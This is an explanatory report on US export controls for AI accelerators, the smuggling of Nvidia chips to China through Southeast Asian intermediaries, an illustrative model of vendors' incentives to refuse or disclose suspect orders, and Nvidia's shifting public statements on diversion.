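# AI chip vendors' incentives and the policing of smuggled accelerators

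## How AI chips are sold, restricted and smuggled

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors for training and running artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, is the leading designer, and developers worldwide compete for its H100, H200 and B200 chips. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022 because it regards the computing power as a military and intelligence asset. The chips still reach China, usually through a company in a third country that buys them openly and passes them on.

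The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. But vendors, the companies that sell AI chips or servers containing them, hold much of the evidence of smuggling. A vendor knows who placed an order, how large it was and where the goods went first, but it also makes money from the sale.

### From the designer to the data centre

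Nvidia designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to others. A foundry, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes the silicon, and the foundry or a packaging company joins it to memory and tests the result. These firms work to the designer's order and have no contact with the chip's end user. They can also be mistaken about who the designer is. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), repeats an allegation that the Chinese group Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out extra checks for foundries and packagers in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Manufacturers must now presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless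 they can overcome that presumption.

Nvidia typically sells its chips to a server maker such as Super Micro or Dell, which builds them into computers, often eight to a server. The server maker sells to a cloud company, either directly or through a distributor. Nvidia learns about these later buyers mostly from its partners' reports. The server maker knows the name on the order, the delivery address and the serial numbers it shipped. A distributor knows who pays and which freight company collects the crates, but the payer may be a cloud operator, a reseller or a shell company with a rented office. Only the cloud company can see which customers log in to use the chips. Once the servers leave the warehouse, companies further up the supply chain get no further information about them unless somebody visits the site or the hardware sends back data.

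Smugglers operate in the part of the supply chain between the server maker and the data centre. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect, because observers underestimate how many tactics smugglers have and how much harder these are to detect in combination. It proposes tightening this part of the supply chain by having the government certify distributors and require exporters to use approved logistics firms with digital waybills, which are harder to forge than paper ones.

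### The export rules since October 2022

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* describes the October 2022 restrictions as the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. Chip designers, including Nvidia, responded with products that performed just below the limits. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened those limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), most of which took effect on 17 November 2023. The revised controls covered more chips and extended to countries in the Middle East. They also applied to overseas companies headquartered in China, so a Chinese group could no longer simply buy through a subsidiary in Singapore.

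In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before the rule was to take effect, that it would not enforce it. No replacement followed for eighteen months. During that time a Singaporean or Malaysian company without a Chinese parent could buy advanced chips without a licence. Reuters links the growth of data centres in such countries to this gap.

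Meanwhile, policy towards China itself loosened. President Trump said on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, a strong chip though no longer Nvidia's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on 13 January 2026 for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar products (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). BIS now reviews licence applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* attaches conditions, including a cap on volume, customer checks and testing.

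Between December 2025 and May 2026, US officials approved the export of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million that American firms had asked to send, according to figures from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Reuters reported the figures, and the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa relayed them in *САЩ са разрешили износа на близо 900 000 модерни чипа*. It is unknown how many of the approved chips shipped. Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. Its newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, remain barred from export there.

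The rules in force in December 2026 took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had announced them on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (US agencies now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", under an executive order.) According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed over whether to issue it.

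The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted. No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided that the exporter files reports. The reports are monthly and list the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the destination, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a sixth destination, the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and creates a control on renting out computing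 power.

### Diversion and rental

Diversion means moving a lawfully sold chip to a buyer, place or use that the export rules forbid. Court cases show the common methods. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the nominal buyer in one Florida prosecution was Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal. In Houston, prosecutors allege that goods at a warehouse were stripped of their Nvidia markings and relabelled with an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". In a Los Angeles case, shipments left the United States with papers for Malaysia or Singapore, which looked valid because shipments to those countries did not then require a licence.

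Chinese customers can also rent chips that stay in, say, a Malaysian data centre whose owner may lawfully have them, and send work to them over the network. Until November 2026 this looked legal. The 2023 controls barred exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, they did not expressly specify whether that covered computing delivered as a service. In older guidance quoted by WilmerHale, BIS had told cloud providers that selling computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because nothing was shipped to the user.

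The November rule sets a threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed that regulators calculate by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than that amount. National Law Review calculates that the threshold equals 758 H100s or 334 B200s. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting capacity between linked sites. The control also applies after the sale. A data centre that later takes on large Chinese customers must get a licence then, and those already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date to get one. Computing used exclusively to recommend products or content to consumers is exempt if the parties file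 a report.

BIS also maintains that some rental has been illegal since 2023. It reads the older phrase "for an entity" as having always covered chips for a data centre whose exclusive or primary remote user was a Chinese company, with "primary" meaning more than half of the computing. It advises companies that read the phrase more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the agency's claims about past deployments as contestable, and a defendant could cite the earlier guidance. The dispute matters to vendors because sales that everyone involved regarded as lawful may turn out to be violations.

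Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud firm and large Nvidia customer, rented chips to Chinese companies and has also been under investigation for diversion. Such overlap makes trade statistics hard to interpret, because unusually heavy chip imports into Southeast Asia could reflect smuggling, rental or both. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts smuggled and remotely accessed chips together at almost half. Subtracting one figure from the other suggests a smuggled share of around a quarter, but this is only a loose estimate because the figures come from different analysts.

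### What the law requires of a seller

A seller's liability depends largely on what it knew. Many of the export regulations apply only where a company has "knowledge" of the buyer, the use or the destination, which includes being aware that a fact is highly probable. A company can also violate the regulations by causing or aiding someone else's violation.

BIS guidance builds on this with the idea of a red flag, an abnormal circumstance suggesting that goods may be headed for a forbidden user, use or destination. An order for data-centre processors from a property company with no completed deals would be an example. The seller must investigate a red flag and find an explanation before going ahead. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Nvidia that a seller that proceeds without one risks being found to have had knowledge, and that deliberately avoiding bad news can count as an aggravating factor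 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

The November 2026 rule makes this general duty specific for data centres. A supplier must now obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether persons in China or another listed country directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the rule presumes that the supplier has knowledge unless the supplier first resolves the doubt. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that even where no licence is necessary, the supplier must warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

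The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum penalties. A wilful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The criminal fine is trivial for a large seller, but the civil penalty grows with the deal and could reach $1 billion on $500 million of servers. BIS can also take away a company's right to export.

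### How many chips have been smuggled

Nobody has a direct count of AI chips smuggled into China. The most-cited estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) by Grunewald and Fist (2025), who fed open-source evidence into a probabilistic model. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). Part of the supporting argument is circumstantial. CNAS notes that China has a long record of smuggling American technology and that Nvidia's chips outperform what Chinese buyers can get legally. These reasons make smuggling likely but are little help in estimating its volume, which helps explain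 why the range is so wide.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated a higher total over a longer period, 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100 equivalent is a unit of computing power, and a B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so the number of physical chips could be much lower. To check its model, Epoch AI added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to about 300,000 equivalents. Some of those chips may never have reached China, but the institute thinks the true total is almost certainly higher because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed.

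In October 2026, Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* relayed an account from Bloomberg's sources that US officials, who work from a different kind of evidence, now believe China has already smuggled more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. Bloomberg had earlier reported that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for that many. The officials' figure is a minimum, with no stated period or published method, and is compatible with both of the modelled estimates.

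CSIS cites a fourth, less reliable estimate from analysts who believe that over a million "intentionally downgraded" Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since 2022. Nvidia made its downgraded chips for lawful sale to China and could sell them there for much of that time, so the figure probably mixes legal trade with smuggling. The other evidence points strongly to a total of more than 100,000 smuggled chips, and several hundred thousand is plausible.

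Nvidia has treated smuggling as insignificant. Its co-founder Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a claim that has become hard to maintain as defendants plead guilty. The company told Bloomberg in October 2026 that Huawei's progress meant Chinese buyers had no need to smuggle, but Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* describes Chinese demand for Nvidia's processors as still very strong.

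### The prosecutions

At the start of December 2026, EconoTimes counted five US prosecutions with 14 defendants. It reported that these had led to guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. The table lists four US cases, with dates and values from Warren's letter, Tom's Hardware and EconoTimes.

| Announced | Case | Alleged value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | Processors sent through Malaysia and Thailand | Millions of dollars | Arrests announced |
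| 8 December 2025 | H100 and H200 exports and attempted exports | $160 million | Justice Department says it shut the network down |
| 19 March 2026 | Three people linked to Super Micro | About $510 million | One guilty plea, sentencing due 8 September 2027; co-founder pleaded not guilty, due in court 3 May 2027; one defendant at large |
| 1 October 2026 | Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer | Over $300 million | Arrested and arraigned; faces up to 20 years in prison |

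Lui's case involves the earliest alleged shipments. Prosecutors say that he and unnamed partners used false paperwork to move servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and that the buyers included the Chinese government. Nearly two years or more passed between the last of those shipments and a public charge. In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip had entered China.

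The American defendants include company owners, brokers and, in the Super Micro case, senior people at a server maker. The indictment in that case charges neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

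## What a seller gains and loses by checking its buyers

A vendor that suspects a buyer of smuggling can refuse the order without saying why, or it can refuse and also make the diversion public. The two acts have very different costs. A simple, illustrative model helps explain why a company might readily refuse suspect orders but say nothing about them. The model uses hypothetical starting numbers and assumes the seller cares only about money.

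### The choice over a single order

Refusing an order costs the seller its profit margin, but only if it cannot sell the same chips to someone else. In return, the seller avoids the fine it would have risked by shipping. Let V be the value of the order, m the margin, r the chance of resale and p the chance of a fine, and let the fine be twice the value of the order. Refusing then pays when:

m × V × (1 − r) < p × 2V

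Suppose a seller has a $100 million order with a 70 percent margin and a 90 percent chance of finding another buyer. Refusing the order carries a 10 percent chance of losing $70 million in profit, an expected loss of $7 million. If filling it carries a 5 percent chance of a $200 million fine, the expected cost is $10 million, so refusing leaves the seller $3 million better off on average.

Disclosure could also cost the seller sales that are now legal, because news of smuggling gives governments a reason to tighten the rules. If the seller has $20 billion of these sales and disclosure adds half a percentage point to the chance of losing them, the expected loss is $100 million in revenue, or $70 million in profit. Even the lost profit is far more than the seller gains by refusing the order. The seller therefore does best to refuse quietly and publicly deny that smugglers are getting its chips.

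| Effect on the seller | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Margin lost by refusing | $100 million × 70% × 10% | −$7 million |
| Fine avoided by refusing | $200 million × 5% | +$10 million |
| Legal sales put at risk by disclosing | $20 billion × 0.5% | −$100 million |

The value of the order appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, so the seller should treat large and small suspect orders alike. The result is quite sensitive to the other inputs. Refusing is no longer profitable if the chance of a fine falls below 3.5 percent or the chance of resale falls below about 86 percent. With only a 50 percent chance of resale, refusing would cost $35 million on average, and a seller that cared only about money would ship. Disclosure costs the same $100 million whether the suspect order is worth $1 million or $1 billion.

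The model explains silence better than denial, because a false denial can cause trouble with investors and Congress. But when a reporter or senator asks directly, declining to answer looks like an admission. The seller could also report its suspicions to BIS in confidence, which avoids headlines, but the agency may still tighten the rules because of what it learns. Some information does seem to reach the authorities this way. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Nvidia said its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers.

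A seller that checks a buyer before shipping can still refuse the order. After the chips have shipped and the buyer has paid, an inspection can do little for the seller except produce evidence against it. Because its liability depends largely on what it knew, a seller may feel safer not looking, despite the rules against deliberate ignorance. Reporting past sales may earn the seller leniency. In the example, the expected fine is 10 percent of the value of the goods and disclosure costs $100 million, so even if a report removed the risk of a fine entirely, it would save the seller money only if suspect past sales exceeded $1 billion.

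Gerut describes what looks like a real case of quiet refusal. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 a buyer in a smuggling group ordered 750 servers for $170 million, and that 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for China. The group had lined up phony buyers in Thailand and faked the certificates naming the end users. Compliance checks at one company, which remains unnamed, stopped the purchase. The group then tried to order another 500 servers, but that deal also failed. The authorities arrested one of the three alleged conspirators in March 2026, and the other two surrendered.

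### Nvidia's margins and its chance of resale

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, is slightly higher than the margin in the example. It was 75.0 percent in the quarter to July 2026 according to Nvidia (2026), and 74.8 percent in the following quarter according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Gross margin is the right measure for a single order because the company pays for its research and offices whether or not the order goes through. At 75 percent, the expected loss from refusing rises from $7 million to $7.5 million.

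A high chance of resale is also plausible, at least for the newest chips. In November 2025, Jensen Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025). GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the company's chief financial officer still described supply as a bottleneck in August 2026. When supply is that short, a seller can usually sell a refused buyer's chips to the next customer.

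Older chips are harder to sell. Nvidia took a $400 million charge for surplus H200s over six months in 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】英偉達確認向華交付H200芯片，惟銷售收入佔數據中心業務不足1%* (2026). Chinese regulators had objected to the purchases, and demand fell. The charge shows how a slump could change the seller's calculation, since refusing an order might leave it with stock it could not sell.

The model also assumes that the seller refuses one order at a time. If a company had to turn away a whole class of customers, it would need to find new buyers for billions of dollars of chips, and a 90 percent chance of resale would be optimistic. The short-selling firm Culper Research estimated that China accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in the year to January 2026, much of it through Southeast Asian intermediaries. Cingari's *Huang Is Out of the Game* points out that Culper had bet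 on a fall in Nvidia's shares. Culper's figure also covers rented computing as well as smuggled hardware. Even a much smaller share would make a general refusal more expensive than the single-order example suggests.

Server makers have much thinner margins than Nvidia because chips account for most of the price of an AI server. If a server maker's margin is 10 percent, refusing the $100 million order costs it only $1 million on average, against the same expected fine of $10 million. It should refuse even if the chance of a fine is only 0.5 percent. On these numbers, server makers have a stronger financial reason than Nvidia to turn suspect buyers away, yet Super Micro's co-founder is among the defendants in the US smuggling cases. In the model, a company is a single decision-maker, but the executive who closes a deal may gain from it personally and leave the shareholders to pay any fine.

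### How much legal business is at risk

The $20 billion of legal sales in the example is close to Nvidia's reported revenue from China. Customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong accounted for $19.7 billion of its $215.9 billion revenue, or 9 percent, in the year to January 2026, according to the copy of its annual report in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. The year before, they accounted for $25.0 billion of $130.5 billion, or 19 percent.

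These figures are an imperfect measure of what Nvidia could lose, because they include products other than AI accelerators and classify sales by where Nvidia's direct customer is headquartered, not where the chips end up. A sale through an American server maker can count as American revenue even if the servers go to a Chinese user. Cingari gives an example from trade records that Culper cited. The Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud firm under investigation, imported $4.6 billion of products between December 2024 and January 2026, including $4 billion from Aivres, a server maker based in San Jose, California.

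The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia adopted the headquarters method in 2025 and said it better represented the geography of its business. The change removed Singapore as a separate line in the accounts. Under the old method, based on billing addresses, Singapore had accounted for $10.2 billion, or 22 percent of revenue, in the quarter to July 2025. An accounting professor quoted in UA.News' *Nvidia removes Singapore from geographic reporting* said that no one could tell from public information whether export controls had anything to do with the change.

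Much of what Nvidia has tried to protect in China is future sales. On 3 December 2025 its chief executive lobbied President Trump and Republican senators to let it sell competitive chips there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). After Trump said he would allow H200 exports, a UBS analyst estimated that they could bring in $5 billion to $10 billion a quarter (wallstreet-online's *UBS stuft NVIDIA CORP auf 'Buy'* (2025)). But in the quarter to July 2026, H200 sales to China came to less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue, or under $890 million, etnet reports. Demand for other Nvidia chips was still high. Chinese companies had ordered about six million RTX Pro 5500 chips, worth around $70 billion, and expected to receive about 1 percent of them in the following months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China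 clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*.

Southeast Asia may matter more to Nvidia's current income. The company booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72 percent in a year, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. This is an upper limit on its sales to the region, and probably a very loose one, because the subsidiary also records some sales to Taiwan and China. A senior Singaporean official said in early 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore itself made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue (Gao and Hawkins 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*).

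The German market report *KI-Chip-Exportregeln* notes that Nvidia does not publish separate revenue for the countries that came under the licence requirement in November 2026. Technews.lt's *NVIDIA AI pajamos gali mažėti dėl JAV administracijos sankcijų* cites a UBS estimate that Malaysia alone accounted for 12 percent of revenue. If that share held for the whole year to January 2026, Malaysian sales were worth about $26 billion. So $20 billion is a reasonable figure for the legal sales at stake, and the true amount could be several times higher.

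The half a percentage point is much harder to check, because nobody can observe how much a disclosure changes the chance of new rules. Evidence of smuggling does not always lead to tighter rules. Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China on the same day in December 2025 that the Justice Department announced a large smuggling case. But the United States imposed its November 2026 controls soon after reports about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia then told server makers to stop shipping to four Southeast Asian countries. With tens of billions of dollars at stake, even a small increase in the risk of new rules is expensive.

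### What export violations have cost companies

The 5 percent chance of a fine is also a guess, but the assumed fine can be compared with real penalties. The closest match is the penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. The company agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping $126 million of equipment through South Korea to a restricted Chinese company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). That is twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. The company also had to commission audits of its compliance programme, and the executives and compliance staff responsible no longer work there. Dibble's *Export Enforcement Update* adds that the settlement included a three-year denial of export privileges. Regulators often suspend such orders for as long as the company complies.

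Other penalties have been smaller in relation to the goods. The largest BIS has imposed was $300 million, in 2023, on the hard-drive maker Seagate, which had sold about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei. The fine was roughly 27 percent of the sales. If a chip seller expected a fine in that proportion, the expected cost of shipping the $100 million order would fall from $10 million to about $1.4 million. Refusing would cost $7 million, so the seller in the example would ship. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million to BIS, along with fines and forfeitures to the Justice Department. Gerut reports that Cadence admitted its employees had transferred technology to a Chinese university with links to nuclear-weapons simulation.

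Each of these three companies was penalized for supplying the restricted buyer itself, not for what a customer's customer had done. An AI chip vendor whose products pass through a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company before they are smuggled is in a stronger legal position. Its chance of a fine could easily be below the 3.5 percent at which refusing the sale becomes more profitable than making it.

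Penalties also arrive late. The Applied Materials shipments ran from November 2020 to July 2022, according to Applied Materials (2026), and the settlement came more than three years after the last one. A lawyer quoted by Gerut expects cases now under investigation to take several years to produce indictments or civil actions. The sums are small relative to the largest vendor's profits. Nvidia earned $63.7 billion in operating income in the quarter to July 2026, which is equivalent to the $252 million settlement about every nine hours.

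Enforcement is becoming stricter, however. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over illegal transfers of chip technology to China in the twelve months to May 2026, and the administration has requested funding for 1,077 positions, which would double the agency's export-control workforce. More investigators would raise the chance of a fine, which would encourage refusals more than disclosure.

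### Gatekeeper liability

Lawmakers can change these incentives by making sellers responsible for what their buyers do. Legal scholars call this gatekeeper liability. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people without the right to work. A gatekeeper prevents wrongdoing by withholding something the wrongdoer needs, such as an auditor's signature or, in this case, a server.

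Kraakman contrasts gatekeepers, who refuse to take part in misconduct, with whistleblowers, who report it to the authorities. A law that fines a company for shipping to smugglers gives it a reason to refuse them, but no reason to tell anyone about them unless the law also requires or rewards reports.

He sets four conditions for this kind of liability to be worthwhile. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter the wrongdoers, and gatekeepers must not have enough reason of their own to act. Gatekeepers must also be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, and the law must be able to get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

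Chip smuggling clearly meets the condition about deterrence, since many smugglers work abroad through front companies that they can abandon. Whether it meets the condition about reliability is more doubtful, because a buyer refused by one server maker can go to another, so a single careless seller weakens the efforts of the rest. Nvidia is better placed to prevent this because most of the chips come from it, but it is further from the final buyer.

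Vendors also fit the theory imperfectly because they gain more from looking away than an auditor does. An auditor earns a modest fee from a client whose fraud may be worth many times as much, so a moderate penalty can outweigh the reward for ignoring the fraud. A chip designer keeps about three-quarters of the price of every chip, including those that smugglers buy, so it takes a larger or more likely penalty to deter the designer.

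Van Loo's more recent *The New Gatekeepers* examines companies that do the regulator's work on a larger scale. Under the rules he studies, firms must reserve the right in their contracts to inspect third parties, and must pressure or punish those that break the law. He sees this as a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that a badly designed version gives companies power without accountability. The November 2026 export rule is a step toward this approach, since it requires suppliers to ask data centres about the data centres' customers. Gao and Hawkins relay a report that, before the rule, Nvidia had already asked Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought.

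### Limited visibility and weak controls

A less calculating explanation for lax policing is that vendors cannot see what happens to their chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang told senators in December 2026 that the smuggled products came from "our customers' customers' customer". He added that servers often sit in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre sets them up, so an idle server is not necessarily suspicious. Smugglers also try to deceive sellers. Police in Singapore arrested several people accused of misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment.

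Poor management may also explain part of the problem. Lawmakers said Huang had portrayed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for export compliance, while Teter told them he was not in charge of it. Representative Brian Mast concluded that the company probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Applied Materials attributed its violations to a misunderstanding of the rules. These accounts are self-serving or come from political critics, but companies do neglect work that nobody is clearly responsible for.

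It is hard to tell whether a seller lacks information or is protecting its legal market, because a company that loses little from smuggling has little reason to pay for better controls. If it only lacks information, we would expect it to act on any it receives and to welcome ways of getting more. If it is protecting its legal market, we would expect it to act privately, play down the problem in public and resist anything that would produce evidence.

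Nvidia's treatment of Megaspeed partly fits the second pattern. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), and kept publicly denying that there was evidence of diversion. But Nvidia says it acted on a suspicion after Megaspeed blocked some inspections, and that it still has no proof of smuggling. A cautious company could refuse a customer on those grounds without believing it had anything to disclose.

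### Reputation and the risk of prison

The model so far leaves out what happens if a seller stays silent and someone else exposes the smuggling. Nvidia's shares fell about 27 percent in November 2026, and the rating agency S&P put the company on watch for a possible downgrade over governance concerns, according to *US-Exportregeln für KI-Chips* (2026). The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* reports that by the Senate hearing, Nvidia's market value was more than a trillion dollars below the year's high. Smuggling was only one of several causes, as investors were also reacting to the chief executive's affairs, the new export rules and fears of an AI bubble.

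Even a small part of such a fall would change the result of the worked example. Suppose 1 percent of a trillion-dollar loss, or $10 billion, came from the discovery that a company had hidden what it knew. If silence raised the chance of that outcome by one percentage point, its expected cost would be $100 million, the same as the cost of disclosure. The real chance of exposure is surely higher, because prosecutors, journalists and short sellers are all looking into the trade. The comparison is rough, since market value reflects many years of profit and the $20 billion of legal sales is a single year's revenue. Still, it suggests that a seller with a long view might do better to disclose.

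Exposure can also make it harder for a company to protect its legal market. *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects*, a Reuters report carried in The Standard, suggested that Huang's departure could weaken Nvidia's lobbying as Congress considered tighter controls. He returned as chief executive on 23 November, but ten days later senators from both parties were questioning his honesty.

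Executives face a personal risk of prosecution. Nvidia warns in its annual report, which the Senate Banking Committee quotes, that violations could lead to criminal sanctions against its officers and employees. A small chance of prison may matter more to a senior manager than any fine on the company, which is a strong reason to refuse an obviously suspect buyer. It is a weaker reason to investigate a doubtful one, because the most serious charges require proof that the person acted wilfully, and an executive who has read a damning internal report is easier to convict than one who never asked for it.

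## How Nvidia answered the evidence of smuggling

For about a year and a half, Nvidia told reporters that smugglers were not getting its chips into China, or not in significant numbers. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, dropped that position in December 2026, when he had to answer under oath. Before then, he and the company had variously denied that smuggling happens, that it is practical, that it matters and that Nvidia knew about it. These claims need to be checked separately, because Nvidia could have been wrong about smuggling but honest about what it knew.

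### Public statements from May 2025 to December 2026

The table lists Nvidia's main statements alongside what was public at the time through the press or the courts. Most of the quotations come from CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* and The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*.

| Date | Statement | What it denied | On the public record by then |
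|---|---|---|---|
| Start of May 2025 | Accounts of smuggling are "tall tales" | That diversion is practical | Singapore prosecutors had indicted executives of an Nvidia customer |
| 17 May 2025 | "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" | That diversion happens | The Singapore indictment, and press reports of companies in nearby countries buying chips for China |
| 20 November 2025 | Checks at data centres "found no diversion" | That diversion happens | Press reports on Megaspeed; the Justice Department announced arrests that day |
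| December 2025 | No proof or tips about "phantom data centers" | That Nvidia knew | A US case over $160 million of chips |
| October 2026 | Diversion is "insignificant" | That diversion matters | US cases worth about $970 million, some guilty pleas, and nine indictments in Taiwan |
| 29 October 2026 | Nvidia "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed had deployed | That Megaspeed diverted chips | Nvidia's earlier admission that it had identified only "substantially" all of them |
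| 3 December 2026 | Computers with Nvidia chips do get smuggled into China, but Nvidia never knowingly diverted any | That Nvidia knew | All of the above, and the US blacklisting of Megaspeed |

Huang had taken the same position in private. Near the end of the Biden administration, while officials were drafting limits on Nvidia's global sales, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, asked him about chips passing through Malaysia. Huang disputed that there was a problem, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Nvidia later said the administration had never given it "actionable information" or identified a smuggled data centre in a controlled country.

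Nvidia made the "tall tales" remark in reply to the AI developer Anthropic, which had written that smugglers hid chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia told CNBC that its products were too large, heavy and sensitive to smuggle that way. Two weeks later, Huang made a similar argument at a trade show in Taipei, saying that a Grace Blackwell system, a full cabinet of chips, weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a pocket or a backpack. But prosecutors accuse smugglers of sending servers as ordinary freight with false papers, and weight is little obstacle to that. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip’* (2025) observed that criminals manage to smuggle stolen cars. It added that Nvidia had described its chips as impossible to find after sale, which is hard to reconcile with Huang's remark that the systems are "fairly easy to keep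 track of".

Tom's Hardware took Huang's "no evidence" claim to be about the then-new Grace Blackwell systems. That would have been easier to defend, but Huang had said there was no evidence of "any AI chip diversion". The Singapore indictment, which accused the executives of defrauding server suppliers, was already evidence of a kind. A businessman had shown off smuggled H200s on social media. Malaysia's imports of advanced processors had risen by more than 3,400 percent, although lawful data-centre construction could account for much of that. Huang could fairly have called diversion unproven in May 2025, but there was some evidence of it.

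In November he went further, telling a Fox News podcast that Nvidia had followed up every report of smuggling and "it's just not been true". On 20 November he told Bloomberg that the company had "chased down every single concern" and had repeatedly tested and sampled data centres around the world. By then the Financial Times had reported that $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally, and the New York Times had questioned Megaspeed's purchases, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Nvidia notes.

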